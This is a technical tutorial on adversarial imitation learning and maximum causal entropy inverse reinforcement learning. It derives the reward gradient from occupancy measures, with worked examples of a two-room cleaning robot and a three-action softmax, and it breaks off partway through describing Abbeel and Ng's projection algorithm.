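# Learning a reward model from the difference between expert and policy behaviour in adversarial imitation learning

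## Learning from demonstrations: the setting and the quantities involved

Adversarial imitation learning is a family of machine learning methods that train a program to behave like an expert, using recordings of the expert's behaviour. The expert is whoever or whatever produced the recordings, such as a human driver, another program or a person writing example answers. These methods train a *policy*, the learner's rule for choosing actions, together with a *reward model*, a function with trainable parameters that scores those actions. The policy learns to earn higher scores, while the reward model learns to score the expert's behaviour above the policy's. The approach grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from observed behaviour a reward that would explain it. Its best-known form is GAIL, from Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016).

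Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function from the start, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and the kerb, and perhaps a mild preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could put numbers on those trade-offs. Engineers usually adjust such a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right, although it is much easier to show someone how to drive.

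### A small decision problem

The setting is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $p_0(s)$ over starting states, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

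A cleaning robot works in a flat whose only two rooms are a hall and a kitchen. It starts in the hall. At each step it can stay or try to move to the other room. A move succeeds with probability 3/4; otherwise the robot stays where it was. The kitchen is the dirty room, so each step there gives a reward of 1, while each attempted move reduces the reward by 0.2 because it uses battery. With $\gamma = 0.8$, a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $0.8^t$.

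A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *expected return* is the discounted reward it collects on average:

$$J(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

An expert that always tries to leave the hall and always stays in the kitchen has an expected return of 3.5. A policy that chooses between staying and moving with equal probability gets about 1.38. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return when $r$ is known. In imitation learning, the learner does not know $r$ and has only *trajectories*, which are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions.

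### Copying the actions, or inferring the reward

*Behavioural cloning* uses such recordings directly as labelled examples, training a model to predict the expert's action from the state. It needs no simulator and no further contact with the environment. It can work well even with a small network. ALVINN, a driving system that Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1980s, fed camera images to a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) counts its drive across North America among the field's first successes.

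A policy's own actions determine which states it meets next. If a cloned driving policy drifts towards the verge, it faces a view missing from the recordings, because the expert never drifted. The policy has learned nothing about that view, so it is more likely to err again, a problem called *compounding error*. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting bound on lost reward grows with the square of the task's length. Roughly, if the policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, the probability that it makes any mistake is at most about $\varepsilon H$. In the worst case, the first mistake loses the reward of all the remaining steps, of which there are up to $H$, so the bound on the expected loss is about $\varepsilon H^2$.

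This quadratic growth in $H$ is less serious than textbooks often suggest. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is minus the log of the probability the policy gives to the expert's action. If the expert is deterministic and follows the same rule at every step, and the learner's class of policies contains that rule, the gap in reward between the expert and the learner grows only linearly with $H$. If the expert randomises, quadratic growth is still unavoidable in the worst case. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, the gap, as a share of the achievable reward, did not widen as the task got longer.

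The analysis by Foster and colleagues does not extend to deterministic policies over continuous actions, such as steering angles and motor torques, because it requires the learner to match the expert's action probabilities in a strict sense that these policies cannot achieve. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator that learns from recordings alone has an error exponentially larger in $H$ than its error on the expert's data, even though the systems themselves damp out disturbances. More complex policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at once, can avoid this exponential growth, as can cloning from sufficiently varied demonstrations.

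Inverse reinforcement learning first finds a reward that accounts for the expert's behaviour, then trains a policy to maximise it. Interaction with the environment protects the policy from compounding error, because the policy reaches states the expert never visited and receives a score for them. Ho and Ermon argued more broadly that compounding error is not an issue here, because the learned function ranks whole trajectories instead of fitting single decisions. That seems too general, since the lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues also covers inverse reinforcement learning when the learner gets no further interaction with the environment. The interaction requires solving a reinforcement learning problem inside the training loop.

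A designer can also build assumptions into the reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies the version of inverse reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, on which GAIL builds. It proves that with unlimited demonstrations this version yields the same answer as a maximum-likelihood fit over the policies that the allowed rewards would produce. In that limit, the reward's only effect is to restrict the set of possible policies. A good restriction can carry over to new situations. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that learned a reward for foot placement as a function of terrain features and could then plan its steps on different ground.

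### Occupancy measures

Comparing an expert with a policy takes a description of behaviour that covers the whole run. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

For the cleaning robot it is a table of four numbers.

| State and action | Expert | Coin-tossing policy |
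|---|---|---|
| Hall, stay | 0 | 1.56 |
| Hall, move | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Kitchen, stay | 3.75 | 0.94 |
| Kitchen, move | 0 | 0.94 |

Both columns add up to 5, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$, the total discounted time available. Some papers, including *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025), multiply the entries by $1-\gamma$ so that they sum to one and form a probability distribution. This factor doesn't affect comparisons between expert and policy because it scales both equally.

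To get from occupancy to return, write the expectation in $J$ as a sum over time steps and, within each step, over pairs weighted by their probability. Then swap the two sums. All the discounted visits to a given pair collect into its occupancy, which leaves

$$J(\pi, r) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

For the expert this is $3.75 \times 1 + 1.25 \times (-0.2) = 3.5$, as before. Most of the later mathematics uses this formula. With the policy held fixed, return is *linear* in the reward, so raising the reward of one pair by one unit raises the return by exactly that pair's occupancy. Return is also linear in the occupancy measure, but not in the action probabilities, because changing what the robot does in the hall changes how much time it spends in both rooms.

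Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. The entries have to respect the environment's dynamics, which they do when, for every state $s$,

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a')$$

These are the *flow constraints*. The left side is the discounted time spent in state $s$, and the right side is the probability of starting there plus the discounted inflow from every state-action pair that can lead there. For the expert in the hall, the right side is $1 + 0.8 \times \tfrac14 \times 1.25 = 1.25$, where the second term comes from failed attempts to leave.

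Conversely, any non-negative table that satisfies the constraints is the occupancy measure of some policy, given by $\pi(a \mid s) = \rho(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')$. Ho and Ermon take the theorem that policies and valid occupancy measures correspond one-to-one from *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, by Syed, Bowling and Schapire. However, the policy is unique only in the states it visits, because in any other state the division is zero by zero. For example, a robot that always stays in the hall has the same occupancy measure whatever it would have done in the kitchen.

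This match between policies and tables lets us search over tables instead of policies. Because the constraints are linear, any weighted average of two valid tables is also valid, and the set of valid tables is a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid with no dents. Finding the best policy for a known reward then means maximising a linear function over that polytope.

### Feature expectations

A table with one entry per pair is fine for two rooms and hopeless for a motorway. The early work therefore assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r_w(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ lists measurable facts about a state-action pair and $w$ holds their weights. In Abbeel and Ng's driving case the features might indicate whether the car has just hit another one, or whether it is in the middle lane. Substituting this reward into the formula for return gives

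$$J(\pi, r_w) = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ contains the policy's *feature expectations*, the discounted sum of feature values it collects on average. The robot's reward has two features, "in the kitchen" and "attempts a move", with weights 1 and −0.2. The expert's feature expectations are 3.75 and 1.25, and the coin-tosser's are 1.88 and 2.5. Feature expectations use fewer numbers than the occupancy measure, and the reduction is much greater in larger problems. Abbeel and Ng tested one environment on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with one feature for each 16 by 16 block, so 64 numbers summarised a policy's behaviour over more than 16,000 states. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the feature expectations are the same as the occupancy measure.

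We can easily estimate feature expectations from recordings by summing the discounted features along each trajectory and averaging over trajectories. If a policy and the expert have the same feature expectations, they earn the same return under any choice of weights, including the unknown true weights. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the two vectors are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, and the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most one, the returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$. This guarantee holds even if the learner doesn't find the true weights.

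### Why demonstrations do not settle the reward

Demonstrations alone cannot determine the true weights. If the robot receives the same reward $c$ for every action in every state, and no policy can end the run early, then every policy has return $c/(1-\gamma)$. Every policy is therefore optimal, so a constant reward can explain any behaviour, including the expert's. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy and treated it as a key difficulty in all the cases they studied.

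Ruling out constants doesn't help much. With a reward of 1 per step in the kitchen, the expert's policy is optimal for any movement penalty from zero to just under 3, so we can't learn from the recordings whether saving battery matters very little or a great deal. More recordings of the same expert in the same flat would not narrow the range. Gleave and Toyer (2022) separate harmless ambiguities from harmful ones in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Rescaling the reward by a positive number never changes which policy is best, and neither does potential shaping, a particular way of adding bonuses and penalties that cancel out over a run. Other differences do change the best policy, perhaps only in states the demonstrations never reached, where the learner has no evidence about which reward is right.

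An algorithm therefore needs a rule for breaking ties. Ng and Russell suggested preferring the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. GAIL and most current methods are based on maximum causal entropy, which picks the policy with the most random action choices among those that match the expert's feature expectations.

Under this rule, each step of reward learning compares the current policy's occupancy measure with the expert's. The algorithm raises the reward for state-action pairs the expert visits more often and lowers it for those the policy visits more often, in proportion to the difference. The policy then adapts to the new reward, and the comparison is repeated. For the coin-tossing robot, the first step raises the reward for staying in the kitchen by 2.81 and lowers the other three entries, with the largest drop, 1.56, for staying in the hall.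 The reward for moving out of the hall falls by 0.31, even though the expert always makes that move when it is in the hall, because the coin-tossing robot stays there longer and so attempts the move more often. A cloning algorithm would have made that action more likely. The robot will still learn to leave the hall, because doing so lets it reach the reward for staying in the kitchen. Once it visits every pair as often as the expert does, the differences are zero and the reward stops changing.

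## How the reward gradient is derived

The update that raised the robot's reward for staying in the kitchen is a gradient step on a loss function. The loss depends only on the reward, because the policy in it is the solution to an optimization problem defined by the reward. Most of the derivation shows that we can ignore how this solution changes with the reward when we differentiate the loss.

### The loss

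The *causal entropy* of a policy is the discounted sum of the randomness of its action choices, each given the state it is in:

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl(-\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\bigr)\right]$$

The coin-tossing robot's policy has an entropy of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ at every step, so its causal entropy over a discounted lifetime of 5 steps is 3.47. The expert never randomises, so its causal entropy is zero.

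Let $r_\theta$ be a reward model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\pi_E$ be the expert's policy. The loss is the best attainable value of expected return plus causal entropy, minus the expert's expected return:

$$L(\theta) = \max_\pi\bigl[J(\pi, r_\theta) + H(\pi)\bigr] - J(\pi_E, r_\theta)$$

Ho and Ermon start from the same expression but use costs instead of rewards. The policy that attains the maximum is the *soft-optimal* policy for $r_\theta$, written $\pi_\theta$ below.

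The entropy term rules out the degenerate answers from the previous section. Without it, a reward of zero everywhere would give a loss of zero, the lowest possible value. The term raises this loss to 3.47 for the robot, because the best policy can still gain entropy by choosing each action with a coin toss.

The expert is one of the policies in the maximum, so the first term is at least $J(\pi_E, r_\theta) + H(\pi_E)$. The loss is therefore at least the expert's causal entropy, $H(\pi_E)$. The two are equal exactly when the expert is soft-optimal for $r_\theta$, which is what it means for a reward to "explain" the demonstrations.

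### Differentiating through the maximum

Changing $\theta$ changes the reward, which changes the soft-optimal policy and therefore where the robot spends its time. By the *envelope theorem*, we can find the gradient without the derivative of the policy with respect to the reward, which would be awkward to compute.

Write $F(\pi, \theta) = J(\pi, r_\theta) + H(\pi)$ for the quantity inside the maximum. By the chain rule, the derivative of $F(\pi_\theta, \theta)$ has two parts:

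$$\frac{d}{d\theta}F(\pi_\theta,\theta) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}\bigg|_{\pi=\pi_\theta} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial \pi}\bigg|_{\pi=\pi_\theta}\frac{d\pi_\theta}{d\theta}$$

The second part is zero. The policy $\pi_\theta$ maximises $F$, so a small change to its action probabilities that keeps their sum at one has no first-order effect on $F$.

Another way to see this is to hold the policy fixed at $\pi_\theta$ and plot $F(\pi_\theta, \cdot)$ against the reward parameters. The curve of the maximum over policies never lies below this fixed-policy curve, because re-optimising the policy cannot lower $F$. The two curves touch at the current $\theta$ without crossing, so if both are smooth, they have the same slope there.

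What remains is the derivative of the return with the policy held fixed. The entropy does not contain $\theta$, and the return is the sum of $\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r_\theta(s,a)$ over all pairs, so

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_{s,a}\bigl[\rho_{\pi_\theta}(s,a) - \rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\bigr]\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a)$$

This is the average of the reward's parameter gradient under the policy, minus the same average under the expert. Gradient descent subtracts it. The *reward gradient*, meaning the direction that improves the fit, therefore has the expert first, and with step size $\alpha$ the update is

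$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\sum_{s,a}\bigl[\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a) - \rho_{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\bigr]\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a)$$

For any reward model with reward gradient $g$, a small step of size $\alpha$ along $g$ increases the expert's return minus the current policy's return by about $\alpha\lVert g\rVert^2$, provided the policy stays fixed. The effect on a single state-action pair is less certain because pairs share parameters. A step that raises the reward for common expert behaviour can also raise it for behaviour the expert never shows.

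The argument assumes that the policy maximises its objective. If the policy is only partly trained, the second term of the chain rule does not vanish. The later section on updating the reward early covers this problem.

### Linear rewards and neural networks

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r_w = w \cdot \phi$, its gradient with respect to the weights is the feature vector. The reward gradient then reduces to the difference in feature expectations between the expert and the current policy, $\mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\pi_w)$. When the reward is zero, the soft-optimal robot maximises only entropy, so it chooses its actions by coin toss. The first step therefore raises the weight on "in the kitchen" by about 1.9 and lowers the weight on "attempts a move" by 1.25. Both signs match the true weights of 1 and −0.2, but the ratio is well off and later steps have to correct it.

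In this linear case, the loss is also convex in the weights $w$. For each fixed policy, $F$ is linear in $w$. The maximum of linear functions is convex, and it stays convex after subtracting the expert's return, which is also linear in $w$. Gradient descent with sensible step sizes therefore cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

For a neural network, the chain rule splits the same formula into two factors. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) bases its training procedure on this split. A network computes a reward for each state from that state's features. The procedure then solves the decision problem with these rewards and computes how often the resulting policy is expected to visit each state. The expert's visit counts minus these expected counts form the error signal at the network's output, and ordinary backpropagation uses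 it to compute the gradient for the weights. A classifier trains in much the same way, using the difference between the correct label and the predicted probability as its error signal. The linear method is the special case in which the network has a single linear output and no hidden layer.

Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the formula with one demonstration at a time. Their learner compares the visits in that demonstration with the occupancy its own policy would have from the same starting state, then updates immediately. This is the stochastic version of the gradient, which is noisier but needs fewer demonstrations per step.

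### Soft value iteration

Every one of these updates needs the soft-optimal policy. Its form comes from a small problem with one state and one decision. Suppose action $a$ is worth $Q(a)$ and we want the probabilities $p(a)$ that maximise average worth plus entropy. Let $V = \log\sum_a \exp Q(a)$ and let $q(a) = \exp(Q(a) - V)$, which sums to one. Then

$$\sum_a p(a)\bigl[Q(a) - \log p(a)\bigr] = V - \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

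The last sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from $p$ to $q$, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is never negative and is zero only when $p = q$, so that is the best choice, and the best value is $V$.

In a longer problem the worth of an action includes what the policy can still collect afterwards. Substituting the one-step answer at every state gives the equations of *soft value iteration*:

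$$Q(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

$$V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \qquad \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \exp\bigl(Q(s,a) - V(s)\bigr)$$

Replacing the log-sum-exp with a maximum would give ordinary value iteration, the standard method for solving a decision problem with a known reward. For a task with a fixed last step, one backward pass from the end solves the soft equations, and the policy may differ from step to step. Gleave and Toyer explain that for an endless task with $\gamma$ below 1, repeating the update converges to the same solution from any starting guess, because each pass shrinks the distance between any two guesses.

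Even with the true reward, the solution has the cleaning robot leave the hall with probability 0.65 at each step and stay in the kitchen with probability 0.73. This policy is better than choosing actions by coin toss but much worse than the expert's. The equations give entropy a fixed weight relative to reward, so the size of the rewards determines how random the policy is. Multiplying every reward by ten would make the policy nearly deterministic.

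The expert in the flat never makes a random choice, but no finite reward makes a soft-optimal policy perfectly deterministic. Gradient descent on the expert's demonstrations therefore keeps scaling the reward up, ever more slowly, and the expert's and the policy's occupancy measures become equal only in the limit.

### The same gradient from maximum likelihood

We can also derive the same loss by maximum likelihood. We assume that the expert follows the soft-optimal policy of some unknown reward, then choose the reward parameters that make the recorded actions most probable.

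The log-probability of an action is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Expanding $Q$, the discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\bigl(r_\theta(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\bigr)\right]$$

Each $V(s_{t+1})$ appears once with a plus sign at step $t$ and once with a minus sign at step $t+1$, with the same discount. Everything cancels except the first value, which leaves

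$$J(\pi_E, r_\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\bigl[V(s_0)\bigr]$$

The soft value of the starting state is the best attainable return plus entropy, so this equals $-L(\theta)$. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as maximising the likelihood.

In the robot example, two ways of calculating the loss give the same result. Under the true reward, the robot's soft value in the hall is 5.21 and the expert's return is 3.5, so the loss is 1.71. The loss can also be calculated from the log-probabilities of the expert's actions. The expert moves out of the hall for a discounted total of 1.25 steps, each adding $-\log 0.65 \approx 0.43$, and stays in the kitchen for 3.75, each adding $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. With unrounded probabilities, the sum is 1.71.

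Gleave and Toyer obtain the gradient from this side without mentioning the envelope theorem. The derivative of a log-sum-exp is an average weighted by the softmax probabilities, and those probabilities are the policy. Hence

$$\nabla_\theta V(s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\Bigl[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,\nabla_\theta V(s')\Bigr]$$

Unrolling this from the starting state sums the reward's gradient with respect to its parameters along the policy's trajectories, which gives the policy's term in the formula. Differentiating the expert's return gives the other term.

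The likelihood interpretation has two caveats. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the discount raises the probabilities of later actions to a power less than one, so the "likelihood" is no longer a proper probability of the recordings. The cancellation also assumes that the recorded transitions occur at the rates given by the environment's transition probabilities, which is only approximately true for a finite set of recordings in a random environment.

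The likelihood view is useful when the reward is not linear. In the linear case, a zero gradient means that the policy matches the expert's feature expectations, and the policy is the most random one that does so. With a neural network, a zero gradient means that the expert and the policy agree on the average of $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$, which takes the place of the features. But this gradient depends on the parameters and changes during training, so there is no fixed set of averages for the policy to match. Kamalaruban and colleagues note that for general rewards there may be no constrained entropy problem whose solution is the soft-optimal policy they use. The loss is also no longer convex in the parameters, so different starting weights can lead to different rewards.

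For any reward model, the gap between the loss and its lower bound is the discounted Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's action probabilities to the policy's, over the states the expert visits. If a network can represent a suitable reward, its loss is therefore still lowest when the policy copies the expert. Gleave and Toyer say that the non-linear version appears to work well in practice. Recent theory still treats linear and non-linear rewards differently. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which studies large populations whose members each respond to the crowd's average behaviour, derives a convex problem for linear rewards and uses soft value equations for a richer class.

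An *energy-based model* gives each object $x$ an energy $E_\theta(x)$ and a probability proportional to $\exp(-E_\theta(x))$. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) shows that the model's maximum-likelihood gradient lowers the energy of data and raises the energy of the model's own samples. This is the rule derived above if the objects are trajectories and the energy is minus the return. The logarithm of the normalising constant equals the maximum, over all distributions, of entropy minus average energy, which is the same variational form as the first term of the loss. Training an energy-based model requires fresh samples from the model at every step, and here producing them means solving a reinforcement learning problem. Training a second model to represent the maximising distribution turns the loss into a two-player game, which leads towards GAIL.

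### Rewards as prices

A third derivation starts with no reward at all. Among all policies whose occupancy measure equals the expert's, find the one with the highest causal entropy:

$$\max_\pi H(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho_\pi(s,a) = \rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\ \text{ for every } (s,a)$$

Taken literally this is a strange request, because the constraints already fix the policy in every state the expert visits. With a short list of features to match there would be a real choice. The constraints are useful for their *Lagrange multipliers*, the standard device for turning a hard constraint into a charge for violating it. Call the multiplier for each pair $r(s,a)$ and form

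$$\Lambda(\pi, r) = H(\pi) + \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\bigl[\rho_\pi(s,a) - \rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\bigr]$$

If the multipliers are treated as the reward, the sum is the policy's return minus the expert's return. Maximising $\Lambda$ over policies gives the loss $L$, and minimising $L$ over the multipliers is inverse reinforcement learning. When the constraints are on features, the multipliers are the feature weights.

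The rewards are therefore Lagrange multipliers on the constraint that the policy's occupancy matches the expert's. The reward for a state-action pair rises when the policy visits that pair less often than the expert does, and falls when the policy visits it more often. Once the occupancies match, the rewards also measure how strongly the constraint limits the policy's entropy. If the expert's occupancy shifted slightly from one pair to another, and the environment's dynamics allowed the policy to match it, the highest attainable entropy would fall at a rate equal to the second pair's reward minus the first's.

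The problem has to be convex for the Lagrange multipliers to recover the constrained solution. Gleave and Toyer point out that it generally isn't convex when the variables are action probabilities, because return is a nonlinear function of them. Ho and Ermon write the problem in terms of occupancy measures, which makes the constraints linear and the entropy strictly concave, so the optimal multipliers determine the policy uniquely.

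*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) also requires that some policy can satisfy the constraints and that the solution gives every action some probability. The deterministic robot expert fails the second requirement, so its weights grow without bound. To fix this, the paper lets the constraints hold within a small margin, which amounts to penalising large weights. This is also sensible when the expert's averages are estimated from only a few recordings.

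The algorithm that follows from this view is *dual ascent*. Each round has four steps.

1. Solve the soft value equations for the current reward, which gives the policy.
2. Roll that policy forward through the transition probabilities to get its occupancy measure, or its feature expectations.
3. Subtract these from the expert's, estimated from the recordings.
4. Take one gradient step on the reward parameters and go back to step 1.

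Whether the procedure is called ascent or descent depends on the sign convention. Ho and Ermon minimise negative entropy, so they maximise the dual, while the same procedure written with rewards minimises $L$. They use the dual ascent interpretation to explain why classical inverse reinforcement learning is slow. Dual ascent suits problems whose inner step takes little compute, but here each inner step is a whole reinforcement learning run.

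### Why the entropy has to be causal

The first version of the method used a different entropy. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) maximised the entropy of the distribution over whole trajectories, subject to matching the expert's features. When each action has only one possible outcome, as in the paper's model of taxi routes on a road network, this gives each possible trajectory $\tau$ a probability proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$, where $R(\tau)$ is its total reward. Two routes with the same reward are therefore equally likely, and a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward.

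For environments with random transitions they multiplied this by the probabilities of the transitions along the way, on the assumption that the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. The assumption fails when outcomes matter. The entropy of a trajectory splits into the causal entropy of the actions plus the entropy of the transitions, so maximising the total pays the policy a bonus for choosing actions with unpredictable results. The exponential formula has a related defect. Dai and Du show that it changes the value equation to

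$$Q(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \log\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\exp V(s')$$

where the causal version has the plain average of $V(s')$. A log-average of exponentials is dominated by the best outcome. It treats luck as something the policy can choose, for a fee equal to minus the log of the probability.

Gleave and Toyer illustrate the danger with an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). A traveller can take a detour that always reaches the goal, or a shortcut that reaches it half the time and otherwise ends in a ditch. The reward is 1 for the goal and −100 for the ditch, with no discounting.

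The trajectory model gives the detour a weight of $e^1 \approx 2.72$, the successful shortcut half that weight, and the failed shortcut almost none. Normalising these weights gives a traveller who takes the shortcut one time in three and almost always avoids the ditch. No real traveller could achieve this, since half of all shortcuts end in the ditch whatever the traveller wants. Making the ditch ten times worse has practically no effect, because the failed shortcut's weight is already negligible. The causal model compares expected returns, 1 for the detour and −49.5 for the shortcut, and gives the shortcut a probability of about $10^{-22}$. Gleave and Toyer add that the trajectory model can even prefer the shortcut if discounting favours the quicker route strongly enough.

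The error does more harm when we use the model to infer a reward from recordings. Suppose the expert takes the detour 99 times in 100, and the rare shortcuts succeed and fail equally often. In the trajectory model, success and failure have equal transition probabilities, so their frequencies can differ only if their rewards do. They are equally frequent in the recordings, so an exact fit must give the ditch the same reward as the goal and attribute the expert's caution to an extra reward of $\log 99 \approx 4.6$ for the detour itself. The causal model can fit the same recordings with no extra reward for the detour and a ditch that is 9.2 worse than the goal. This is the sensible explanation, though the causal model also allows others, because we can't tell from a single choice between two routes whether the expert is avoiding the ditch or prefers the detour itself.

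Ziebart and colleagues introduced the causal version in 2010. They reasoned that an agent does not know what state it will land in until it has acted, so a model of its action at time $t$ may depend only on what has happened up to then. They proved that, given only the feature averages and the environment's dynamics, the resulting policy has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by log-loss, among all predictors that use only past information. The older approach has no such guarantee in random environments.

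They also tested it on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances, using five deliberately noisy recordings of an attempt to hover. A competing method performed poorly because it looked for a cost under which the demonstrations were strictly optimal, and no such cost existed. The controller derived from the causal-entropy fit achieved a lower true cost than the demonstrations.

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) replaces the 2008 approximation of the trajectory model with a proper derivation. Among the trajectory distributions that match the expert's features, the model is the one closest to the environment's own dynamics in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Snoswell et al. also found that the published algorithms computed the model's gradient only approximately, and that exact gradients recovered better rewards. The model is still optimistic,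 because it can raise the probability of transitions that lead to good outcomes, which no policy can do. When transitions are deterministic, the transition entropy is zero, so the two versions coincide and the simpler exponential formula is safe to use.

### A worked example with three actions

The whole procedure fits in a table if there is only one state and the run ends after one choice among three actions. The occupancy of an action is then its probability. The expert chooses the actions with frequencies 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Each action has its own reward, all three rewards start at zero, and the step size is 1. Because there are no later steps to plan for, the soft-optimal policy is the softmax of the rewards, $\pi(a) = \exp r(a)/\sum_{a'}\exp r(a')$, and the reward gradient is the expert's frequencies minus the policy's probabilities.

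| Steps taken | Rewards | Policy | Reward gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.367, −0.133, −0.233 |
| 1 | 0.367, −0.133, −0.233 | 0.464, 0.281, 0.255 | 0.236, −0.081, −0.155 |
| 2 | 0.603, −0.215, −0.388 | 0.552, 0.244, 0.205 | 0.148, −0.044, −0.105 |
| 10 | 1.024, −0.258, −0.766 | 0.692, 0.192, 0.116 | 0.008, 0.008, −0.016 |
| Limit | 1.066, −0.187, −0.880 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 |

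The second action shows that the gradient depends on the current policy. Its reward falls at first because the initial uniform policy picks it more often than the expert does. By the tenth step the policy picks it slightly less often than the expert does, and its reward is rising again. After 40 steps the policy's probabilities match the expert's to three decimal places. The loss falls from $\log 3 \approx 1.099$ to its minimum of 0.802, which is the entropy of the expert's choices.

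We can read the limit off without running anything. The gradient is zero when the softmax of the rewards equals the expert's frequencies, so

$$r(a) = \log \pi_E(a) + c$$

for some constant $c$. The constant is arbitrary, since adding the same amount to every reward leaves a softmax unchanged. Here it is 1.423, because the entries of each gradient sum to zero and the rewards therefore keep the total of zero they started with. If the expert had never chosen the third action, the formula would ask for the logarithm of zero, and that reward would sink forever.

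When the policy matches the expert, the gradient is zero, but the first action's reward is still 1.25 higher than the second's and 1.95 higher than the third's. A new policy trained on these frozen rewards with the entropy bonus would learn the expert's action probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 without seeing a demonstration. Without the bonus, it would learn to choose the first action every time.

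## Early algorithms and the limits they place on the reward

The early algorithms all raise the reward where the expert goes more often than the policy, and they differ in what stops the reward from growing. Hold the policy fixed, leave out the entropy term, and look for the weights that best separate the expert from the policy. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi_E, r_w) - J(\pi, r_w) = w\cdot\bigl[\mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\pi)\bigr]$$

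The expert's lead is linear in $w$, so it has no largest value. Against the coin-tossing robot, the true weights of 1 and −0.2 give the expert a lead of 2.125, and weights ten times as large give a lead of 21.25. An algorithm therefore has to confine the weights to a bounded set or add a regulariser, such as the entropy bonus. The choice of set also determines how the algorithm measures a mismatch and whether the learner can do better than its expert.

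### Weights in a unit ball

Abbeel and Ng allowed any weight vector of length at most one. An inner product with a fixed vector is largest when the two point the same way, so

$$\max_{\lVert w\rVert_2 \le 1} w\cdot\bigl[\mu(\pi_E)-\mu(\pi)\bigr] = \lVert \mu(\pi_E)-\mu(\pi)\rVert_2$$

The best weights are the difference in feature expectations divided by its length, which is a rescaled version of the reward gradient for a linear reward. For the robot, these weights are 0.83 for "in the kitchen" and −0.55 for "attempts a move". The policy that does best against this reward has the feature expectations closest to the expert's.

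Abbeel and Ng's *projection algorithm* searches for that policy by repeatedly updating a point $\bar\mu$, which starts at the feature expectations of an arbitrary policy.

1. Set the weights to $w = \mu(\pi_E) - \bar\mu$.
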